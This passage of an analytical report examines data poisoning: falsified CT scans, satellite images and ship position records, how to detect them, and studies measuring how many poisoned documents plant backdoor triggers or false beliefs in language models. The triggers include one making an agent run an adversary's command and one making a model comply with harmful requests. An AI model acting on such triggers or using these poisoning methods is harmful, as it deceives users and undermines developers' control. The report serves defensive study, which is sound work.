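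The researchers then explained the attack and showed the radiologists 20 more scans. Added tumours still deceived them 70% of the time and removals 90%, according to the results section, but the introduction gives 60% and 87%. The paper also reports that an existing screening model, which had won a million-dollar competition in 2017, misdiagnosed every patient whose scans were altered. However, the detailed results show that the model still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans. Mirsky and colleagues didn't train any diagnostic model on the altered scans.

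They also connected a device to a working hospital's network and altered scans on their way from the scanner. If a scan is altered before it reaches the archive, the archive's first copy is already false, and hashing that copy later won't reveal the change.

Making a convincing fake now takes less work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested chest X-rays made by two general-purpose image models rather than a specially trained generator. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 study in which 17 experienced radiologists recognised 41% of synthetic X-rays unprompted and 75% once they knew that some were synthetic. Because that study tested human readers, it provides little evidence about training, but it does show that a curator can't rely on specialists to weed out such images by eye.

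### When a model does train on false records

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) fine-tuned a video model that predicts the next frames from a car's front camera. Each training clip had four input frames and four frames for the model to predict. In the poisoned clips, the researchers added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the input frames and left the last four unchanged, so the rider vanished. A separate planning model, trained only on clean data, then used the video model's predictions to choose a path.

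With 5% of clips poisoned, the video model erased the rider from its prediction in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a model fine-tuned on clean clips. The planner chose to keep going when it should have yielded in 90.3% of tests, compared with 17.5%. With 2.5% of clips poisoned, the video model still erased the rider in 86.2% of tests. Ordinary quality scores did not reveal the poisoning, since they were slightly better for the poisoned models than for the clean one.

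The effect spread somewhat to other objects. The poisoned model also erased a rider in blue 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9% of the time. Shuai and colleagues tested one system on recorded clips, not on the road. Their results show that a model can learn a false rule about how traffic moves, but they don't measure how often a car using that model would crash.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for medical images. The researchers poisoned 235 of 4,708 chest X-rays in a small public dataset, then looked for images that stood out in a model's internal responses. In the one configuration reported in detail, they found all 235 without a false alarm. But those images were meant to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour linked to a trigger, and a detector can group images by a shared trigger. Realistic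 fake tumours that differ from scan to scan may not have a shared feature that a detector could use in this way.

Comparable training experiments with falsified satellite images are hard to find. None of the work described here documents an adversary's false images or sensor records in a corpus that a developer used. The shipping data are the closest case, because the false positions were in a commercial feed that a developer could buy.

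### What a signature made at capture proves

Cameras, scanners and transponders can sign each record as they make it. A valid signature identifies the device that made the record, which would help against only some of these deceptions.

| False record | What checking the device's signature would reveal |
|---|---|
| CT scan altered after it left the scanner | The signature no longer matches |
| Generated image of Tacoma | No satellite signed it |
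| HMS Defender's invented voyage | The ship's transponder did not sign the messages |
| Position from a ship under GPS spoofing | A valid signature on a false position |
| Photograph of a dummy landing craft | A valid signature on a misleading picture |

A missing signature is suspicious only if genuine records normally carry one. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that medical scanners sign every scan, which the standard file format for medical images already allows, but as of 2019 they had never seen a hospital imaging network use the feature. For ships, Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory has suggested adding a signature to each AIS message.

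Signing also helps less when the device's owner is the adversary, because a ship's transponder will sign a false position if its crew can feed it one. Raymaker and colleagues describe the Hyperion, a sanctioned tanker that reported false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normally.

### Checks against physics and other sensors

Physical records have to be consistent with the laws of physics, so a curator can check them in ways that aren't possible for prose. For example, shadows in an image can be used to check the heights of buildings. If the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, an object of height *h* on level ground casts a shadow of length *L* = *h*/tan *θ*. The date, time and place determine *θ*, so the height can be calculated from the shadow's length. With the sun at 40°, a 36-metre shadow implies a building about 30 metres tall. If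 the city's records show a two-storey house there, either the image or the records are wrong. This check doesn't detect a well-built dummy, because the dummy casts a real shadow.

Anatomical errors can also reveal a fake scan. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into scans, a cruder method than generating them, the edits cut through airways and had the wrong texture. One radiologist caught all ten fakes but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The generated tumours had no such obvious faults.

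A curator can check whether a moving object's recorded motion is possible. Raymaker and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which predicts a ship's next position from its recent course and speed and then corrects the estimate with each new report. They flagged a position if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 km from the prediction. To rule out brief glitches, they counted an episode only when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were flagged. Positions on land made up 3% of the anomalies, so checking positions against a map would have missed nearly all of them. A motion check might also catch the vanishing rider, unless he was about to leave the frame. Shuai and colleagues left detection to future work.

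One strange track proves little, because a transponder may be faulty or two ships may share an identity number. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) recommends looking for the same anomaly across many vessels. In the hotspots that Raymaker and colleagues found, the affected ships sailed under a median of 30 different flags, which makes a coordinated hoax by their crews unlikely. False alarms are still a problem. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes another detector, lists flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may just be data errors.

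Matching position reports from several ships suggest a common cause, which may be a deception. The ships that appeared at the Jordanian airport reported the same false location because they all relied on the same counterfeit signal. A second sensor confirms the first only if the same trick would not affect both, just as a second article adds little if its author copied the first. Engadget reports that in the warship cases, the false positions came only from receivers on shore, while satellites showed the warships' real positions.

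Repeat imaging applies the same idea over time. A building that exists only in a generated picture will be missing from another satellite's picture the next day. A physical dummy will still appear, but an analyst may notice after a few weeks that it never moves. A second CT scan would reveal that a tumour had been added to the first, but it would give the patient another dose of radiation.

### A tanker missing from its reported position

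Suppose a 330-metre tanker reports its position at 06:00 and 06:20, on a straight course at 12 knots (about 22 km/h). A radar satellite passes overhead at 06:10. Radar works through cloud and darkness, and a large steel hull normally shows up as a bright echo.

1. At 12 knots the tanker covers 3.7 km in ten minutes, so at 06:10 it should be 3.7 km beyond its first reported position. The analyst allows 2 km for errors in timing and location.
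2. The radar image shows no ship inside that circle. It does show one about 330 metres long, 90 km away, that matches no AIS report.
3. To get from the 06:00 position to that echo, the tanker would have had to travel 90 km in ten minutes, or 540 km/h. The report and the echo can't both be right about the same ship.
4. The image itself might be misplaced or wrongly timed. The analyst compares forty other ships in it with their AIS reports, and all forty match.

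The fourth step is also evidence against GPS spoofing across the whole area, because that would have displaced the neighbouring ships too. The most likely explanations are that the tanker deliberately sent a false position or that someone else invented the messages.

Identifying the distant echo is harder, because it may come from another ship of similar length that has switched off its transponder. A detailed photograph can help. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* describes a sanctioned tanker that reported a position off Guyana while satellite images showed it near Venezuela. The company TankerTrackers.com identifies such ships by comparing their appearance with its own photographs. Without such a match, a curator has good reason to drop the tanker's reported positions for that morning, but not to label the echo as the tanker.

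## How much false content does it take to change a model?

The amount of false content needed depends on what the adversary wants to change. Suppose an adversary wants a chatbot to produce gibberish whenever a user types an invented nonsense phrase. No other documents in the training corpus contain the phrase, so none contradict the poisoned ones. But if the adversary wants the chatbot to tell everyone that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, the false documents have to compete with a great many true ones that say Everest is taller.

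People often quote results about triggers as if they applied to beliefs. Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 documents, which comes from an experiment on a trigger, to estimate how many comments an adversary would have to post.

### A trigger that nothing contradicts

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

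The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

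The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the corpus was:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model, or one token in about 29,000
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest, or one token in about 620,000

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of 22, but the attack worked about equally well. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

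Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data.

It also held in fine-tuning, the smaller-scale training that adapts a finished model. Here the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the success rate *S*, given *n* training examples of which *b* are poisoned:

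*S* = 0.86 · *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^*b*

By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples would need only three or four more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could also fit their data, so the exact numbers mean little, but the number of poisoned examples needed clearly depends only weakly on dataset size.

The main experiment does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because the documents were all broadly similar in length. The estimate based on comments depends on the answer. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, about 3% of what Souly and colleagues used. If the number of tokens matters, an adversary would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus instead of 250. Souly and colleagues suspect that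 the effect depends on how many training steps include poison, which would favour counting documents, but they leave this for future work.

They also did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language switch almost disappeared. This was an easy case because the defender already knew which behaviour to train away. They pretrained no models from scratch with more than 13 billion parameters, and they did not try to change a factual belief in any experiment.

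### Four objectives at one corpus size

An earlier study, by a different team from the Poison Fountain study, did test whether poisoning could change a belief, and it followed the models through post-training. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in the usual two stages, first on example answers to imitate, then on comparisons between answers.

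| Objective | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish (denial of service) | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeat a private prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour the wrong side of a comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the adversary's answer |

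The attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed even before post-training, because the models never learned to answer such requests coherently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that teaching this behaviour would take more poisoned data.

The experiments tested lower poisoning rates only for denial of service, the most effective attack studied. Its effect clearly persisted when 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but the paper does not claim clear success at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens.

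Because all the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were trained on the same amount of text, it cannot separate the effect of count from that of proportion. In Souly and colleagues' study, 100 poisoned documents, about 168,000 tokens, failed, while 420,000 tokens worked. Together, the two studies are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens. A fixed proportion is hard to reconcile with both, since Souly and colleagues' 100 documents failed at 0.0014% of the smallest model's corpus, while 0.001% was enough in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, because the poisoned texts differed and only Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

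To test belief manipulation, the researchers wrote 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, and chose one answer in each as the target. For facts, the target was always the false answer. The poisoned documents contained 40 questions for each comparison, with answers favouring the target. The researchers then asked ten new questions and checked whether the model gave the target answer a higher probability than the alternative.

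Poisoned models of every size favoured the target more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, and the bias survived both stages of post-training. The chart of these increases ends at 25 percentage points, so the poison changed a minority of the comparisons. If the hundred comparisons shared the poison equally, each received about a million tokens, more than twice as much as Souly and colleagues needed for a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested beliefs only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so their experiment doesn't show the minimum needed to change them.

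### Which car is better?

Graf and colleagues looked for an effect at lower rates by training models on controlled amounts of poison that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model received poison about one pair. They used five model sizes and three poison rates, measured as shares of tokens. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the adversary's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. They post-trained the models in a single stage on clean chat and safety data.

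The table gives the increase over a clean model in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs, before and after post-training.

| Parameters | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
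| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

Poison shifted the largest model's preferences by 11 to 19 points before post-training, but by only 2 to 3 points afterwards. Each of the three pairs had 20 test comparisons, so the smaller shift amounts to one or two comparisons out of 60 and could easily be noise.

These results came from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", and plain text without labels. At 0.1%, all three formats shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18 to 19 points before post-training. After post-training, the plain text, which most resembles an ordinary comment, had no measurable effect (−0.3 points), while the question-and-answer format had an effect of 2.2 points.

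These models also let us compare the effect of the number of poisoned tokens with that of their proportion, because each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before post-training. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1. With roughly ten times as much poison each, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons, similar numbers of poisoned tokens produced similar shifts, even though the proportions differed by a factor of ten. The match isn't always so close. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by only 11.2.

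So a preference can behave much like a trigger, at least before post-training. One likely reason is that the clean text gave models almost no preference to overcome, since clean models chose the adversary's brand 52% to 55% of the time. A harder test would be a claim that clean text contradicts, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

### What the false documents compete with

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the false answer to a question with probability *f*/(*f* + *t*), where *f* is the number of documents containing the false answer and *t* is the number containing the true one. The size of the rest of the corpus wouldn't matter.

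For a trigger, *t* is zero, so no true documents contradict the false ones, however large the corpus grows. The adversary only needs enough false documents for the model to learn the pattern, which explains why their count matters. For a belief, the adversary needs more false documents as the number of true ones grows. If a corpus contains 40 pages that say Mill Bridge is open, 250 false pages would make up 86% of the pages on the subject. In a corpus ten times as large, with 400 true pages, they would make up 38%. Added to 100,000 true pages about the height of Everest, 250 false pages would make up 0.25%.

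The number of false documents needed to change a model's answer about a well-documented fact should grow roughly in proportion to the corpus, provided the true documents grow with it. For a fact that only a few pages mention, the number of false documents may predict their effect better than their share of the corpus does, because a larger crawl may not find many more pages that mention the fact.

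Real models do not follow frequencies exactly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers built a corpus in which each problem appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer 59% of the time, while models with up to 26 million did no better than chance. This preference could help against careless mistakes, but the paper suggests that it may fail when the errors are consistent with one another, as they normally would be in an adversary's documents.

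Experiments with invented or altered facts suggest that changing what a model believes takes more text than installing a trigger. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training existing models further on synthetic documents that assert a false fact. The models typically began to answer in line with the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and less plausible facts required more. That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for a trigger. These documents came in a separate run after pretraining, so true documents did not dilute them. An adversary who had to spread the false documents through a web-scale corpus might well need more.

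A third possible goal is to make a model worse in general. Here proportion should matter, because training minimises an average error over all the data. If a share *ε* of the data is poisoned, that average is (1 − *ε*) times the error on clean text plus *ε* times the error on poisoned text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, *Δ*, approximately followed

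*Δ* = *C* · *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* varied with model size and training progress. Since each pair had the same training budget, a higher proportion also meant a larger count, so the fit does not separate the two. The formula for the average error is the better argument for proportion. Halder and colleagues had to use higher poison rates than the studies of hidden behaviours. An adversary who only wants to plant a trigger can do so without making the model noticeably worse at anything else.

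### Repetition and rare topics

A model is more likely to believe a false claim when more of its training documents repeat it, but the effect of each extra document soon shrinks. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

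Varying the wording seems to help most with implausible claims. *Believe It or Not* compared 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated until the total amount of training was the same. Repetition worked well for the more plausible facts, but for one implausible fact it lowered the score on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

Graf and colleagues relied heavily on repetition, with only 40 different poisoned texts in each model's training data. The texts were about 50 tokens each, so the largest model would have been trained on each one roughly 260 times at the lowest poison rate and 26,000 times at the highest. A real corpus might not contain so many copies, since developers remove duplicates. But a comment repeated on many different pages can survive if the developer compares only whole pages. Developers can also add repetition by training several times on a favoured source, as the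 makers of Olmo 3 did with arXiv papers.

Rare topics should be easier to poison. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the corpus, and that this relationship emerges early in training. A model that has seen a fact only a few times, such as an obscure drug interaction, may not have learned it, so false documents would have little correct knowledge to override. The study measured how well models learned facts from ordinary data and did not plant false ones, so the claim about poisoning is an inference.

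### Early or late in training

A model can learn a trigger at almost any point in pretraining. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and just before the end. They trained all three at the same learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. Each version learned the language switch after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned text. With 1,024 examples per batch, this took about 4,000 examples, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, so packing poison into a few batches seems to be inefficient.

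Timing matters more for whether the model keeps the behaviour. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. In the fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples placed at the start were mostly ineffective, and 100,000 later clean examples reduced their success almost to zero. Poisoned examples placed at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. They worked much less well when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it commonly does, because the last examples then barely changed the weights.

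An adversary who publishes on the web usually can't choose when a page is used in training, since developers shuffle their data. But many developers now finish pretraining on a smaller set of high-quality text, and a false document that gets into that set could have more influence. True documents that appear later in training should also directly counteract a false belief, which never happens with a trigger. None of these studies varied when false facts appeared in training while true documents about the same facts kept arriving.

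### From small models to frontier systems

No study published in 2026 appears to have directly repeated the 250-document experiment on larger models. The closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), shares two authors with the original, so it is not fully independent. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to run an adversary's command when a trigger appeared. The researchers used only clean data in post-training.

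At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack was more effective on larger models. Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With one type of trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The style of the poisoned text also mattered. In the largest model, two styles at the same poison rate gave success rates of 92.7% and 3.2%.

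They tried lower poisoning rates with a weaker trigger, training one model at each rate. Success fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight rise that the researchers attribute to noise. The lowest rate corresponds to about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, even for triggers. A harder behaviour that has to survive post-training can require far more poison.

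Model size also had opposite effects in two of these studies. After post-training, larger models kept more of the planted command in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, but less of the planted preference in those by Graf and colleagues. A plausible but untested explanation is that ordinary chat data corrects a biased preference but doesn't change the response to a trigger, because the trigger doesn't occur in the data. This doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found that biased comparisons persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The reason may be that they used different post-training data.

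I expect that a few hundred poisoned documents, or a few thousand at most, would still teach a model a simple trigger during pretraining on a modern corpus. Souly and colleagues increased the training data 22-fold between their smallest and largest standard models without needing more poison. The crawled web text in Olmo 3's final mix, at 4.51 trillion tokens, is 17 times as large as the most they used. It is much less certain whether the trigger would survive a commercial developer's post-training.

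The pretraining experiments on beliefs support a weaker conclusion. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 5% of the text in a full training run. They give no evidence that a few hundred false pages could make a frontier model describe Mont Blanc as taller than Everest. An attacker could more realistically target a claim that only a handful of true pages contradict, but none of these studies measured how many false pages that would take in a large model.

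Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could find out how much poisoned data it takes to change a model by planting harmless triggers in their own large training runs at several poison rates, then checking which ones survive post-training. The same method would work for beliefs if developers planted harmless false statements about obscure subjects and counted the true documents that contradict each one.

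## What does a model learn from false documents?

A model that gives a false answer may have learned only to repeat a sentence. Suppose it trained on the page about Mill Bridge and now says that the bridge is closed. If it still sends a lorry across the bridge when planning a delivery route, the page has changed little beyond that answer. If it plans a detour and allows extra time, the page has changed the model's broader representation of the town. Most of the experiments on poison rates measured only which answer the model preferred, so they could not distinguish these outcomes.

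Researchers often describe the deeper change as a belief. They mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true.

### Three tests of belief

*Believe It or Not* reports the most detailed tests, in which researchers planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true and had another model turn that description into 40,000 varied documents. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

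One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). The researchers tested for belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** They set tasks that depended on the fact without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge:** They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
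- **Internal representation:** They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They then checked how the probes classified the planted claim.

Models trained on the documents did well on all three tests for most of the facts. They also gave answers consistent with the false facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. When the researchers instead put a false fact in the model's instructions, the model used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Editing the fact directly into the model's weights worked poorly on every test.

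Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. At the low end, the documents were just paraphrases of one account. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents used the claim much more often in indirect tasks. An adversary who gets one article reprinted widely may therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without changing much else.

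### Which facts took hold

The researchers sorted the facts by how hard they expected them to be to plant:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- Earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV tour in 2022
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
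- Egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

Models usually came to treat the first three kinds of false claim as true. Success with the most recent events is weaker evidence that the training worked, because the original model already treated many of those claims as plausible. The egregiously false claims produced inconsistent behaviour. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

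Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers planted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones, then trained probes to tell true from false using these and 20 facts they hadn't planted. The probes still missed all the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it, but they picked out the subtle and egregious errors. They may have been responding to the synthetic documents' wording, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved those errors.

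*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measures how strongly Qwen3-8B's internal activity points towards words such as "false" and "incorrect" while the model processes a false claim. After training on documents that asserted one false claim, the model no longer showed this signal for that claim. It still showed the signal for other falsehoods, so the training had not removed its general ability to recognise them.

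*Believe It or Not* varied the apparent authority of its training documents by rewriting them to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model's belief hardly changed. However, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models clearly preferred sources with more credible reputations when conflicting claims appeared together in a prompt. So a model might distrust an obscure website when it appears in a prompt, yet learn a falsehood from the same website in training.

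### Documents labelled as false

A developer who suspects that a page is false might keep it and add a warning. *Believe It or Not* tested this by putting a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A second version of the notice also listed the specific false claims. Both versions weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether a labelled document was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was not.

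The researchers suggest that the model may not use its ability to judge documents during training, or that it may register the warning and learn the content anyway. Either is plausible because training adjusts the weights to predict the document's words whether or not a warning comes first. Warnings made a difference only for egregious claims, perhaps because such claims also have to overcome a great deal of the model's existing knowledge.

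One kind of label did work, an instruction at the start of each training conversation that listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed any of the claims. They suggest that the model learned them as part of a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, so developers cannot make crawled web pages safe simply by adding it.

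A label might work better if a developer used it consistently across many documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a model on documents preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. It included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, which suggests that the researchers thought this could happen.

### What changes inside the model

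In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked the change during training. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts. They paired each true answer with a plausible false one, such as "cheetah" with "tiger" for the fastest-running animal. They wrote the true and false statements in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of training examples that were false.

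They also examined the models' internal layers, which process text in sequence. They used the logit lens, a technique that estimates which answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. The right-hand column below shows the average difference between the two answers' scores near the end of a 36-layer model. A positive number means the model favoured the true answer.

| Share of examples that were false | False answers given | Score for true answer minus false answer |
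|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | about −7.3 |

According to the abstract, more than 55% of answers flipped at poison rates of 50% to 100%, but in the detailed results this holds only at rates of 90% and above.

At every poison rate, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false answer. Of the rest, about 7–14% were false at a 10% poison rate, 36–51% at 50%, and at least 73% at 90%. These shares are close to the frequencies in the new training data, even though the models had presumably seen the correct answers many times in pretraining. The test was severe because the new data contained only statements about these 52 facts.

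A model's preferences usually stayed fairly stable for a long stretch of training and then shifted quickly. They changed more for concrete, common facts than for specialised or dated ones, contrary to the expectation that obscure facts are easier to poison. The reason is hard to identify from only 52 facts.

On average, the false answers took over in the last third of the layers. For the cheetah question, the model favoured the right answer until layer 26, then switched to "tiger". For a question about zebras and okapis, it switched as early as layer 9. Churina and colleagues describe the change as replacing the model's internal representation of the fact. The cheetah example could also mean that the original association remains in the earlier layers and the later ones override it.

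Researchers tried to restore a poisoned model's preference for the true answer by copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into one of the poisoned model's layers. This worked in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best in the later layers. The result indicates where the answer is determined, but it doesn't show that the poisoned model still had the correct fact, because the copied state could have supplied it.

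Poisoning also damaged the models' explanations and reasoning. Early in training, a poisoned model could justify a false answer in fluent prose, for instance by explaining that helium has four protons (it has two). Later it kept the false answer, but its explanations broke down into repeated phrases. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning fell sharply, while models trained for as long on unpoisoned data declined only modestly. When asked in Russian, poisoned models gave fewer correct answers than before poisoning. Their Russian answers were more often unclear than their English ones, and less often the planted answer. The planted facts in *Believe It or Not* carried over to other languages more reliably, perhaps because that model was much larger and its training documents were more varied.

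### From an answer to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a false answer also leads to a wrong decision. They trained models on short false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched controls in the same way but with the true capitals. The models then took part in a game called Guess the Capital, which never appeared in the training data.

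The game uses a board of eight cities, including the country's real capital and the false one, here Paris and Berlin. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. Four of the questions have different answers for Paris and Berlin, and the other three have the same answer for both. The rule can correct one wrong answer, so Berlin can beat Paris only if the model answers in Berlin's favour on at least three of those four questions, or on two if a tie-break also goes Berlin's way.

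Tian and Rizoiu also gave each model the start of a sentence about the country's capital and compared how strongly it favoured the true and false cities as the next words. The table gives averages for five of the eight models, each trained on 1,000 statements per country. In the last two columns, the first number is for the control and the second for the poisoned model.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Picks the false capital in the game | Picks the true capital in the game |
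|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Poisoning made all eight models prefer the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but it raised the rate of false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

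Part of this gap comes from the design of the tests. The direct test offers only two cities and uses sentences much like those in training, while the game corrects isolated errors. But the gap appears even before the rule picks a city. On individual questions that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with about 27% to 29% for clean models. The poisoned training data for the two smallest models also kept 465 true statements about each targeted country alongside the 1,000 false ones, so these models still had correct information to draw on.

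The false statements caused other mistakes too. Gemma-2-9B picked the true capital 26.4 percentage points less often, but the false one only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

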